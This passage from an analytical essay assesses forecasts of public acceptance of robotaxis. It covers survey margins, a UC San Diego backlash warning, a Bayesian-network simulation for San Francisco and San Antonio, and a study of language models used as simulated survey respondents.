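Sampling error matters less. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points for its full sample of 5,119 people, and the margin for a share as small as 7 percent is about half that. Only about 250 respondents had ridden, so the riders' figure has a margin of roughly 7 points, which could move the 15.5 percent forecast by about 2 points either way. Pew could halve these margins by surveying four times as many people, but the two extreme forecasts would still be 8.75 points apart.

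Survey estimates of how many people have ridden in a driverless car also differ. Batur and Pendyala put the share at 7 percent in early 2026, while the Miami Herald reports that about 10 percent told Gallup in October 2025 that they had ridden in one. Question wording may explain part of the difference. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had taken one on holiday two years earlier might answer no.

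The true figure could fall outside the range from 6.75 to 15.5 percent. A serious crash could make both riders and non-riders less comfortable, or non-riders could become more comfortable from seeing the cars every day. The free-ride experiment proposed earlier would narrow the range by showing how much of the gap between riders and non-riders is caused by riding. It would have to include nervous people, since they would make up more of the next 25 percent of people to ride than of the first 5 percent.

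### A warning of backlash based on answers from 2021

In March 2026, news reports warned of a possible public backlash against robotaxis, describing research by Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego, who analysed 4,631 answers to a Pew survey. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports that about 85 percent of respondents expected drivers to lose their jobs if driverless cars came into widespread use. More than 46 percent expected the cars to widen the income gap, and about 6 percent expected them to narrow it.

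Wali told reporters that a backlash might follow if nobody addressed these fears. His warning is almost impossible to test as a forecast because it doesn't define a backlash or give a date. If no backlash came, one could also always conclude that somebody had addressed the fears well enough.

The answers were also more than four years old. Pew collected them in November 2021, before AAA's surveys recorded a 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and 2023.

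People who expect job losses do not necessarily oppose the technology. Wali found that people with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of driverless cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to think the cars would disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. The 85 percent therefore includes many potential customers. They might still vote for restrictions, but the survey did not cover that.

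The San Diego protest is some evidence that fears about jobs can lead to political action. A city councillor who chairs the transit system's taxi committee defended it by saying that driverless cars "literally replace people". But the board filed the protest before Wali's findings made the news, so he did not predict it. The actions of a few officials also do not show what most residents wanted.

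Researchers could make the warning testable by predicting that when robotaxis arrive in a city, residents who expect job losses will be more likely than their neighbours to sign petitions or vote for restrictions. Pew surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it could question the members who remain from 2021 and compare cities with and without robotaxis.

### Simulated opinions in San Francisco and San Antonio

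In *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025) tried to forecast how rules for driverless cars would affect people's willingness to ride in them. They surveyed 176 people online in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio. Respondents rated how likely they were to ride, from 0 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). They then rated this again under each of four rules about whom the car should protect in an unavoidable crash, such as always putting pedestrians before passengers.

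The researchers used these answers to build a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of every possible answer under a new rule for each starting answer. Applying these probabilities to the mix of starting answers in a city produces a simulated average for that city. The researchers concluded that the rules would make San Franciscans less willing to ride but San Antonians slightly more willing.

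The San Antonio result contradicts what people there said, as the figures for the rule that always protects pedestrians show.

| Willingness to ride, from 0 to 4 | San Francisco | San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer without the rule | 3 | 2 |
| Median answer with the rule | 2 | 1 |
| Average without the rule | 2.61 | 1.67 |
| Simulated average with the rule | 1.91 | 1.79 |

Nazari and Noruzoliaee call the simulated rise in San Antonio statistically significant, but they give it the same p-value, 0.006, as the drop in people's actual answers.

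The rise comes from the model, which uses the same probabilities for both cities and moves nearly everyone towards the middle of the scale. Under the pedestrian rule, people who start at 0 end up at 1.59 on average, and people who start at 4 end up at 2.12. In San Antonio, 47 percent of respondents started at 0 or 1, compared with 22 percent in San Francisco, so the same shift raises San Antonio's average and lowers San Francisco's.

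The model may be based on too few answers. For a rule that protects child pedestrians, it predicts that people who start with very low confidence in the cars' safety have about a 20 percent chance of ending at each of the five confidence levels. People who start with very high confidence have almost the same chances. It is hard to believe that people's initial confidence would matter so little.

The survey's simpler finding, about riding without any special rule, is more useful. In San Francisco, 62 percent of respondents said they were likely or very likely to ride, compared with 32 percent in San Antonio. This supports predicting that a larger share of people will use robotaxis in San Francisco, though the sample there was also richer and better educated.

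Waymo's ride totals are not yet a fair test of this prediction. The company opened in San Antonio in late February 2026, suspended service in April after the flood mentioned earlier, and resumed in September. CultureMap San Antonio reports that Waymo had only a few dozen cars there, compared with hundreds in San Francisco, and that customers had to join a waiting list. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride from 14 October. It mentions "hundreds of thousands of riders" in the three cities so far but gives no figures for each city, and it may count some people more than once.

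For a fair comparison, Waymo could offer the same fare and a similar waiting time to randomly chosen residents of both cities who have never used the service. If 10 percent accepted in San Francisco and 5 percent in San Antonio, the survey would have ranked the cities correctly and got the ratio about right, but overstated the number of riders sixfold. This experiment would not test the forecasts about crash rules, which would require a company to adopt such a rule and tell its customers.

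### Asking language models instead of people

Some researchers now use language models to simulate survey respondents because a model can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply. Forecasting public acceptance this way would require simulated answers that resemble people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared two ways of measuring language models' attitudes to algorithms. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for each of 27 tasks. Each model's average rating was higher for the human expert, by 5 to 31 points.

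The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One predictor had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models had to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The expert and the algorithm were each better in half of the trials, so a perfect player would have bet on each equally often. But when the task was to predict students' performance, for example, the models bet on the algorithm 70 percent of the time.

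The models' trust ratings resembled people's survey answers and tended to favour human experts most on the same tasks. But when betting, most of the models often chose the algorithm even when the human was better, unlike the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, who avoided an algorithm after seeing its mistakes. A researcher who used the models to predict reactions to a faulty algorithm could have matched the survey answers and still got the behaviour wrong.

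The bets were also hypothetical, since a model has no money to lose. Bo and colleagues call them "revealed" preferences by analogy with human studies, but they are answers to a different kind of question. Comparing the bets with the trust ratings shows that the wording of a task matters, but it cannot replace a comparison with what people do.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, the average difference in trust ratings was close to zero, and the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and the mismatch between ratings and bets had shrunk and slightly reversed. Bo and colleagues warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people, because people still have the biases that these models have partly lost.

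This instability is a problem for calibration too. Researchers could compare a model's answers with real choices and estimate c and s, as they would for a human survey. But a correction fitted to the 2024 models would have adjusted for a bias towards human experts that the 2026 models no longer showed. Researchers would need new behavioural data to check each new model, and they could use those data to calibrate a survey of real people instead.
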